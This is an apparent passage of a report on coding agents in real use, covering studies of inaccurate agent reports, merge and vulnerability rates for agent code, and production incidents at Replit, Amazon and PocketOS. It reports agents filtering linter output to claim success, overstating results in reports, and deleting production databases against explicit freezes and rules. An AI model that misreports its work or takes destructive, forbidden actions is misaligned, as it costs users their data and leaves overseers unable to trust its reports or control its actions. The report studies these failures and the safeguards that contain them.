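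In another case, an agent ran Biome, a linter for JavaScript code, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same line when it has found problems. A developer who had run Biome directly would have seen its full output. Linting an assistant's code is therefore a weaker safeguard if the assistant also runs the linter and summarises the result.

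To find out how common unfaithful reports are, Yang and colleagues took a separate random sample of sessions and examined one report from each, 435 in all. One researcher compared every claim in the reports with the record of what the agent had done, and another verified the judgments. They marked a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went further than the record supported, but not just because no test had been run.

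The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%), and 100 of these had more than one. But the accuracy figures for their automatic detector imply that only about a fifth of the individual claims they could judge were unfaithful.

Other definitions give much lower numbers. Baumann and colleagues cite a separate analysis that found agents overselling their success in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. If an agent tests a plugin with a simulated connection and then says it "should start normally", the claim is unsupported, but many people wouldn't call it misleading. The 37% is best understood as the share of reports containing something a careful reader shouldn't rely on, which could be as minor as a wrong count.

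Tang and colleagues don't compare models, and Claude models wrote 94.9% of the responses in the part of SWE-chat they used, which ends in April 2026. The results therefore can't be used to compare agents from other companies. If honesty in reports varies as much between models as cheating did in Gray Swan's tests, the rate for a particular assistant could be far from the study's average.

It is also unclear whether the problem is getting better. Tang and colleagues found that developers objected less often per message between February 2025 and April 2026, but that inaccurate reports made up a growing share of their objections. When the researchers analysed editor and command-line agents separately, this growth was no longer statistically significant for either group. At least some of it may come from the growing number of command-line sessions, where inaccurate reports are a more common complaint.

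Software can catch many of these claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that compares a report with the record of the session. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The researchers used their own judgments as the answer key, so the detector may share some of their mistakes. The detector also needs the session record, which pull request reviewers often don't have.

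After a user challenged a claim, resolving it took another 4.3 messages on average. The recorded work typically lasted about six minutes, but in a tenth of cases it took more than half an hour. A project can avoid some of this work by having its own server run the tests and linter, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's report of the results.

### Pull requests written by agents

Code repositories show what happened to an agent's work after the session. In 2025, Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan assembled AIDev, a collection of more than 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents. Projects accepted these less often than pull requests by people, although the agents worked much faster. One developer submitted as many pull requests in three days as in the previous three years.

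Miku Watanabe and colleagues studied 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in 2025. Maintainers merged 84% of them, compared with 91% of similar pull requests made without it. They accepted a little over half of the merged ones without changes and asked for changes to the rest. Ramtin Ehsani and colleagues studied about 33,000 pull requests by agents in 2026 and found that maintainers were most likely to merge changes to documentation and build settings and least likely to merge bug fixes and performance improvements. Some of the rejected pull requests failed only because no reviewer took them up.

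So maintainers don't merge everything, and they are more selective where mistakes matter more. But merge rates, like approval rates, don't show how carefully people checked the code. If a project merges 84% of an agent's pull requests, the code may be good, or the maintainers may be reading very little of it.

The number of comments doesn't show whether someone checked the code either. A developer may read every line in the editor before opening a pull request, then merge it within minutes without any comments. Many small projects have only one developer, so there is nobody else to discuss the code with. A long discussion may consist largely of comments from an AI reviewer. AIDev includes the code changes but, as Baumann and colleagues point out, not the prompts or sessions, so researchers can't look up what the developer did before opening the pull request.

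These studies also depend on labels, since they can find an agent's pull request only if it contains the agent's name or some other trace. Code that a developer copied from an assistant and submitted without saying so counts as human work, which makes the human and agent groups look more alike than they are. The Linux kernel has the same problem with contributors who leave out the `Assisted-by` tag.

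### Before and after Cursor

Hao He and colleagues avoided some of these problems in 2025 by studying whole projects. Cursor, an editor with a built-in assistant and agent, leaves settings files in a repository, and they used these files to identify 807 open-source projects that had started using it. They compared how these projects and 1,380 similar ones changed over the same period. If both groups would otherwise have developed in the same way, any additional change in the Cursor projects is an effect of Cursor.

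In their first month with Cursor, the projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. After two months this gain had disappeared. Static analysis warnings rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 41%, and both stayed high. Projects with more warnings and more complex code later slowed down, which may be why the gain didn't last.

Part of the increase in warnings reflects the larger amount of code. A warning also isn't necessarily a defect, as Google's experience with FindBugs showed. But the increases lasted, so these teams evidently didn't clean up the code afterwards, even though a static analyser could have shown them where to start. The models were also from 2024 and 2025. Projects that adopt Cursor may be about to change in other ways too, for example by starting a big new feature.

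### Vulnerabilities in committed code

SWE-chat again provides the most direct evidence from 2026 on what human checkers miss. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a static analyser that looks for security problems, on the files in each commit before and after the change, and counted the problems that appeared only afterwards.

| Who wrote the committed code | New problems per 1,000 added lines | Problems fixed per 1,000 added lines |
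|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| People and the agent together | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Almost entirely the agent | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Code written almost entirely by an agent introduced nearly four times as many problems per line as code written by people. This matters more as vibe coding spreads. Its share of sessions in SWE-chat grew from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Code that people and agents wrote together was hardly worse than human code, and those commits also fixed more old problems per line. This fits the idea that an assistant is fairly safe when someone works closely with its output. But developers choose when to leave everything to an agent, and they may do so more often for new web applications, which have more room for security problems than documentation does.

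The human rate may also be misleadingly low. The rate for all commits together was 0.13. This is so close to the human rate that vibe coding can account for only a few percent of the added lines, although it accounts for 41% of the sessions. The commits without agent-written code must therefore have contained a very large number of lines. If many of these were data or copied libraries, in which Semgrep finds little, they would lower the human rate even if the code people wrote was no safer than the agents' code.

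Even the highest rate is only about one problem per 2,100 lines, and some of Semgrep's findings are probably false alarms. Semgrep also checks only for security problems, so these rates leave out ordinary mistakes like the one in `countPasses`.

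## Failures in production

Many of the security problems that Semgrep finds in a repository never hurt anyone. Incident reports, by contrast, trace harm that has already happened in production, the live system that customers use, back to a cause. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 have enough on the public record to follow in some detail, though Amazon disputes much of what newspapers reported about two of them.

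### A database deleted during a freeze

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app for SaaStr without a developer. He used Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs programs from descriptions in ordinary language. By SaaStr's account, the agent then deleted the app's production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

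Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and had warned the agent about it eleven times in capital letters. According to Fortune (2025), he had also told it not to go ahead without human approval. But the freeze existed only as text in the prompt. An instruction makes a forbidden command less likely but doesn't block it, and SaaStr found that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The agent also had full access to the live data, because Replit used one database for both development and the live app. Lemkin hadn't realised this. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that destroyed the records.

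The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version, would not work. That was wrong, and he recovered the data himself. According to SaaStr, the agent made this mistake because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it. He told Fortune that he had since learned to challenge such statements.

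Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and within days announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically and keep the agent out of the production one by default. Replit would also improve rollback, let the agent read the documentation, and add a planning-only mode. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that the planning mode still wouldn't enforce a freeze.

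During the incident Lemkin wrote, "I understand Replit is a tool, with flaws like every tool", and asked how anyone could use it in production if it ignored all orders. His warnings were more explicit than most users' would be, but they failed because they depended on the agent following them. The separate databases work even if the agent ignores instructions.

### Kiro and Amazon's "user error"

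The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's own AI tools had been involved in at least two disruptions at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing division (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). The more serious disruption, in mid-December 2025, lasted 13 hours. The newspaper's sources were four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

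Engineers had reportedly let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. According to the report, as quoted by TechTarget, the agent determined that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup the service runs in. The exact request isn't public. AWS normally requires a second person to approve such changes, but the AI tools had the same permissions as the staff using them, and nobody else had to approve this one.

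Amazon published a detailed rebuttal and gave further answers to reporters. Its case was as follows:

- The cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. The engineer had "broader permissions than expected", in a statement quoted by The Decoder.
- The same thing could have happened with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It was a coincidence that AI tools were involved.
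- Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, as CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* also reports.
- Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.
- The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of the company's 39 regions. No customers contacted Amazon about it.
- The claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". Amazon had earlier told the Financial Times that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.
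- Amazon had added safeguards anyway, including mandatory peer review for production access.

This is the tool argument applied to an accident, and part of it is right. An agent can't delete a system if its permissions don't allow it, and people cause outages without AI. King (2017) reported in *Here’s Why Amazon’s Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* that a typo brought down a large part of AWS, along with services that relied on it, such as Slack and Trello. That outage did far more damage than the one in December.

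The access settings explain why the deletion was possible, but not why it happened. A linter with the same permissions would have deleted nothing, and an ordinary script would have deleted the environment only if somebody had written that step into it. If the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose the step. An engineer might have chosen it too, so Amazon's comparison with "manual action" is reasonable. But most developer tools don't choose what to do next, so the comparison with "any developer tool" is not reasonable.

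"User error" also covers at least two possible mistakes: giving the role too many permissions and letting Kiro use it. The engineer who used Kiro may not have known how much the role allowed, and if so, might have missed the danger even after reading a permission prompt carefully. If Kiro did show a prompt and the engineer approved it, that would not be unusual, since Claude Code users approve nearly all such prompts.

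Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but this claim is harder to assess because the company didn't publish any figures. Amazon is better placed than most companies to test it by comparing failures per change with and without Kiro.

Amazon's remedy, a rule about production access, fits the view that coding assistants are tools in one respect, because it applies whether an engineer uses Kiro, runs a script or types commands by hand. But it also means that Amazon no longer considered one responsible person a sufficient check.

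### Advice from an old wiki

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, according to Fortune (2026). One lasted six hours and kept customers from seeing product details or completing purchases. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon attributed that incident to an erroneous code deployment.

The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for an internal meeting about the outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned uses of AI that did not yet have good safeguards. Fortune (2026) says that, according to CNBC, someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The deletion may have been an attempt to avoid embarrassment or a correction after someone looked more closely at the causes, and comparing the two versions doesn't show which.

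Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems had allowed an engineering team's mistake to have a broader effect than it should have.

In this case, an engineer's judgement was the check between the AI's output and the live system, and it failed. According to Amazon, the AI only gave advice, so tighter permissions for the tool would not have helped. Amazon hasn't explained why the engineer trusted the advice or which of the outages resulted from it.

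Someone who reads an old wiki page directly can also be misled, but they may notice its date or a reference to a system that no longer exists. An AI's answer can leave those clues out, so "unrelated to AI" seems too strong, even if the weak limits on the damage mattered more. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* mentions lost orders and revenue from all of that week's outages combined, and Amazon says most of those outages had nothing to do with AI.

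Amazon said it had fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance. It denied reports that engineers using AI tools now needed additional approval. Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers* describes a more limited plan for "controlled friction", meaning extra checks on AI-assisted changes to critical parts of the shop, such as pricing. Both accounts may be accurate, since the plan would not cover everyone who uses AI. But if it went ahead, Amazon would be treating some changes differently because AI helped make them, and its public defence of Kiro gave no reason to do that.

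### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote a post about what happened to the company on 24 April 2026, and its hosting provider, Railway, later published its own account.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane writes that he was using the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage, on Railway. To do this it needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also be used to delete volumes.

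The agent sent one command. Nine seconds later, the production database was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept with it.

The project's rules and Cursor's own instructions prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Cursor also advertised guardrails against damage to production systems. Railway gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used Railway's programming interface, where deletion took effect immediately.

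In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab explains that the API had always carried out any request with a valid token because deployment scripts relied on this. That is sensible for a script, since a person has already decided what it should delete. The website delays deletions to protect people who click the wrong button. The agent could make a mistake as a person can, but it sent its request through the API, where that delay did not apply.

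The next day was a Saturday, and customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his clients reconstruct reservations from payments, calendars and emails. When he published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. Railway recovered it soon afterwards, Tom's Hardware reported. The company keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

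Railway now delays deletions through the programming interface by 48 hours too, as well as deletions of the backups. Crane had complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular tasks. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process didn't make it obvious which to choose and that the easiest route gave a token too much access. Railway promised to make the choice clearer.

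Railway's explanation of the accident is almost the opposite of Amazon's. "A human running a CLI command knows why they're running it," Abdelwahab writes, referring to typed commands, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. Each company had a reason to prefer its explanation, since Railway's moves some of the blame to the agent and Amazon's protects a product it sells. Both companies still responded by tightening access.

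Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed instead of checking. Replit's agent had similarly described itself as panicking. These statements are weak evidence of what caused the failures, because an agent's explanations can be as unreliable as its reports about its work. The logs of what the agent read and ran are much better evidence.

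### Where the faults lay

A linter couldn't have caused any of these incidents. Whether one could have caught them depends on which part of the failure it examines.

| Incident | What went wrong | Human check | What a fixed checker might have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent's action and its access to live data | Lemkin's instruction to freeze all changes | The shared database, if Replit had a rule against it |
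| Kiro | The agent's action, according to the newspaper's sources, and excessive permissions | The engineer, without a second approver | The excessive permissions |
| Amazon's shop | Inaccurate advice that a person followed | The engineer's judgement | Probably nothing |
| PocketOS | The agent's action and a token with too much access | Rules that Crane had written for the agent | The token in the project's files |

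Programs much like linters already search files for tokens and compare access settings with fixed rules. They might have found some of these weaknesses before an agent did, but they couldn't have detected that the deletion was a mistake. The command that wiped PocketOS's database was well formed and used a valid token, and it would have been correct if Crane had wanted to remove an unused volume.

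Reading the code wouldn't have helped much either, because the damage came from actions and advice, which never went through a pull request. The public accounts don't attribute any of the four cases to a defect in AI-written code.

Even so, AI-written code may cause many failures. An agent's deletion is easy to trace because the command appears in a log just before the system stops working, but a defect in generated code may have no effect for months and then look like any other bug. Hall (2026) argues in *AI code quality* that most failures are of this less dramatic kind. In one of his examples, an agent writes code to retry a payment request that seems to have failed, but leaves out the identifier that would let the payment service recognise the repeat, so the customer may pay twice. Hall doesn't count such cases, but they would be much less likely to make the news than a deleted database.

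### Large outages without AI

The outages that have affected the most people had other causes. In October 2025 a failure at DynamoDB, an AWS database service, spread through much of AWS. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 15 hours and took many services offline, including ChatGPT. The two disruptions the newspaper linked to Amazon's AI tools were much smaller.

Hall traces the failure to a race condition, a defect in which the result depends on the order in which processes finish. Automated software managed the internet addresses that other programs use to reach DynamoDB. One process, running late, activated an old set of addresses while another was deleting old sets. The second process then deleted the set that the first had just activated, which left the service in that region without an address. The software was conventional automation following fixed instructions. A linter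 would probably not have detected the problem, because each step was reasonable alone and the fault was in their timing.

On 12 November 2026 Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed, along with other services that depended on it. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a defect in Windows that had been present without causing trouble. It affected only the configuration on the servers that pass traffic to Exchange. Three ordinary events then coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North America had reached its busiest hours. ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026) reports that the defect came from a fix Microsoft had prepared for those servers in July.

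Automation also made this outage worse. As servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the remaining ones and overloaded them. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, writes that more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding within two hours and that the outage lasted almost 24 hours. Undoing the latest change didn't help, because the faulty change was months old.

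Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* reports that Microsoft denied AI had caused the outage and said specifically that AI agents weren't responsible. Woodruff concludes that people had written, reviewed and tested the code in the traditional way. That may be true, but someone could have used an assistant to write the July fix even if no agent caused the outage. Without evidence that someone did, this outage can't be counted against AI.

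Both cases support part of Amazon's defence. Software with wide powers was causing serious damage before anyone gave those powers to a language model, and defects were already passing every check. AI-assisted work should be judged against that record rather than against perfect engineering.

### "Four in five" organisations

In a survey reported in October 2026, however, 81% of engineering leaders said their organisation had experienced a production incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, *AI code causes real world production outages*, 2026). The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Undo sells software for finding the causes of bugs, so it benefits if companies worry about bugs.

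The survey covered 300 senior leaders in July and August 2026 at large American and British companies that develop mission-critical software on complex codebases. It therefore can't represent organisations in general. The result is also weaker than the article's headline, because an incident can be less serious than an outage and can be "linked" to AI tools without being caused by them. Amazon's wiki incident would probably count as a linked incident, although Amazon says that no AI-written code was involved.

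The figure would probably be high even if AI-written code were no worse than other code. Suppose every company has ten incidents in six months, each caused by a code change, and AI helped with 15% of all changes. If those changes are exactly as risky as the rest, the chance that none of the ten incidents involves AI is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%. About 80% of companies would therefore have at least one incident linked to AI. So 81% is compatible with AI making changes riskier, safer or neither.

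It is also unclear how the respondents could know the cause of an incident. Someone has to trace it to a particular change and find out how much of that change an assistant wrote. AI-written code is often not labelled, and a senior leader usually hears the result second-hand. In the same survey, 93% said that an AI hallucination had led someone to misdiagnose the root cause of a problem. If wrong diagnoses are that widespread, the leaders' explanations of their own outages deserve some doubt. A company may blame AI for an outage it didn't cause, or fail to notice that AI wrote the faulty code.

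Other companies that sell software tools have run similar surveys. IT Brief UK reports on one by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. Qodo, which sells AI code review, published *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*, and Aikido, a security company, published *State of AI in Security & Development* (2026). The answers vary with what counts as an incident.

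| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | 300 engineering leaders | An incident or outage linked to AI coding tools, in six months | 81% |
| New Relic | Technology leaders | A production failure linked to AI-generated code, in six months | 82% |
| Qodo | 500 engineers and engineering leaders | Any AI-related production incident | 89% |
| Qodo | The same 500 | A complete outage caused directly by AI-generated code | 25% |
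| Aikido | 450 security leaders, developers and security engineers | A serious incident linked to AI code | 20% |

The last two figures are much lower because they cover only serious failures. Even 20% would be a lot if the respondents identified the causes correctly, and the public cases would then be only a small part of the total.

Qodo also found that 40% of respondents at companies with more than 10,000 employees reported a complete outage caused by AI-written code. Only 68% of these companies automatically blocked AI-written code that broke their rules, compared with 79% overall. Qodo suggests that the missing automatic checks help explain the outages. They may, but companies this large also run more systems and make more changes, so they have more opportunities for at least one outage.

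### From cases to rates

Incident reports show how failures happen. One case established that an agent can find a token in an unrelated file and use it to delete a database. But estimating how often agents do this would also require a count of the sessions that went well.

Collecting more cases doesn't show how often agents cause damage unless we also know how many tasks they completed. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That would be about one in 5,300 tasks if agents had completed a million in that time, or one in 5.3 million if they had completed a billion. The list also misses cases that companies kept to themselves. Crane and Lemkin could write about their accidents because they ran the businesses involved, whereas the Kiro incident became public only after employees spoke to a newspaper.

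Several reports of one incident may also share a source. The AI Incident Database lists a number of articles about Kiro, but they rely heavily on the Financial Times's account and Amazon's reply, so they add little confirmation. Databases can also introduce mistakes. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an entry titled *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) that refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. The entry's summary is AI-generated.

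Google's DORA research programme, which studies how teams deliver software, has a better way to measure how often failures happen. In its *Survey Questions*, DORA asks what percentage of changes degrade the service and need a repair, and respondents can answer that they don't know. They don't have to decide whether AI caused the failures. Researchers can then compare the answers from teams that use AI a lot with those from teams that use it less.

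Such comparisons give some reason for concern. Woodruff cites DORA's 2025 finding that teams using more AI delivered more software but less reliably. He also cites an analysis of about 22,000 developers by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work. On teams that had adopted AI heavily, incidents per pull request more than tripled. A larger number of pull requests can't alone explain a higher rate per pull request, but larger pull requests could. The teams that adopted AI fastest may also have been taking on riskier work or recording incidents more thoroughly.

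Woodruff's figures for the big cloud providers are even harder to interpret. A public tracker lists 63 major outages at AWS, Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare since 2020. Of these, 19 happened in 2026, by mid-November, compared with an average of about seven a year over the previous six years. Most of the outages began with a change to a system, so more AI-assisted changes could be part of the reason for the increase, but so could growing demand or more complete records. Woodruff concedes that he can't show that AI-written code caused any of these outages.
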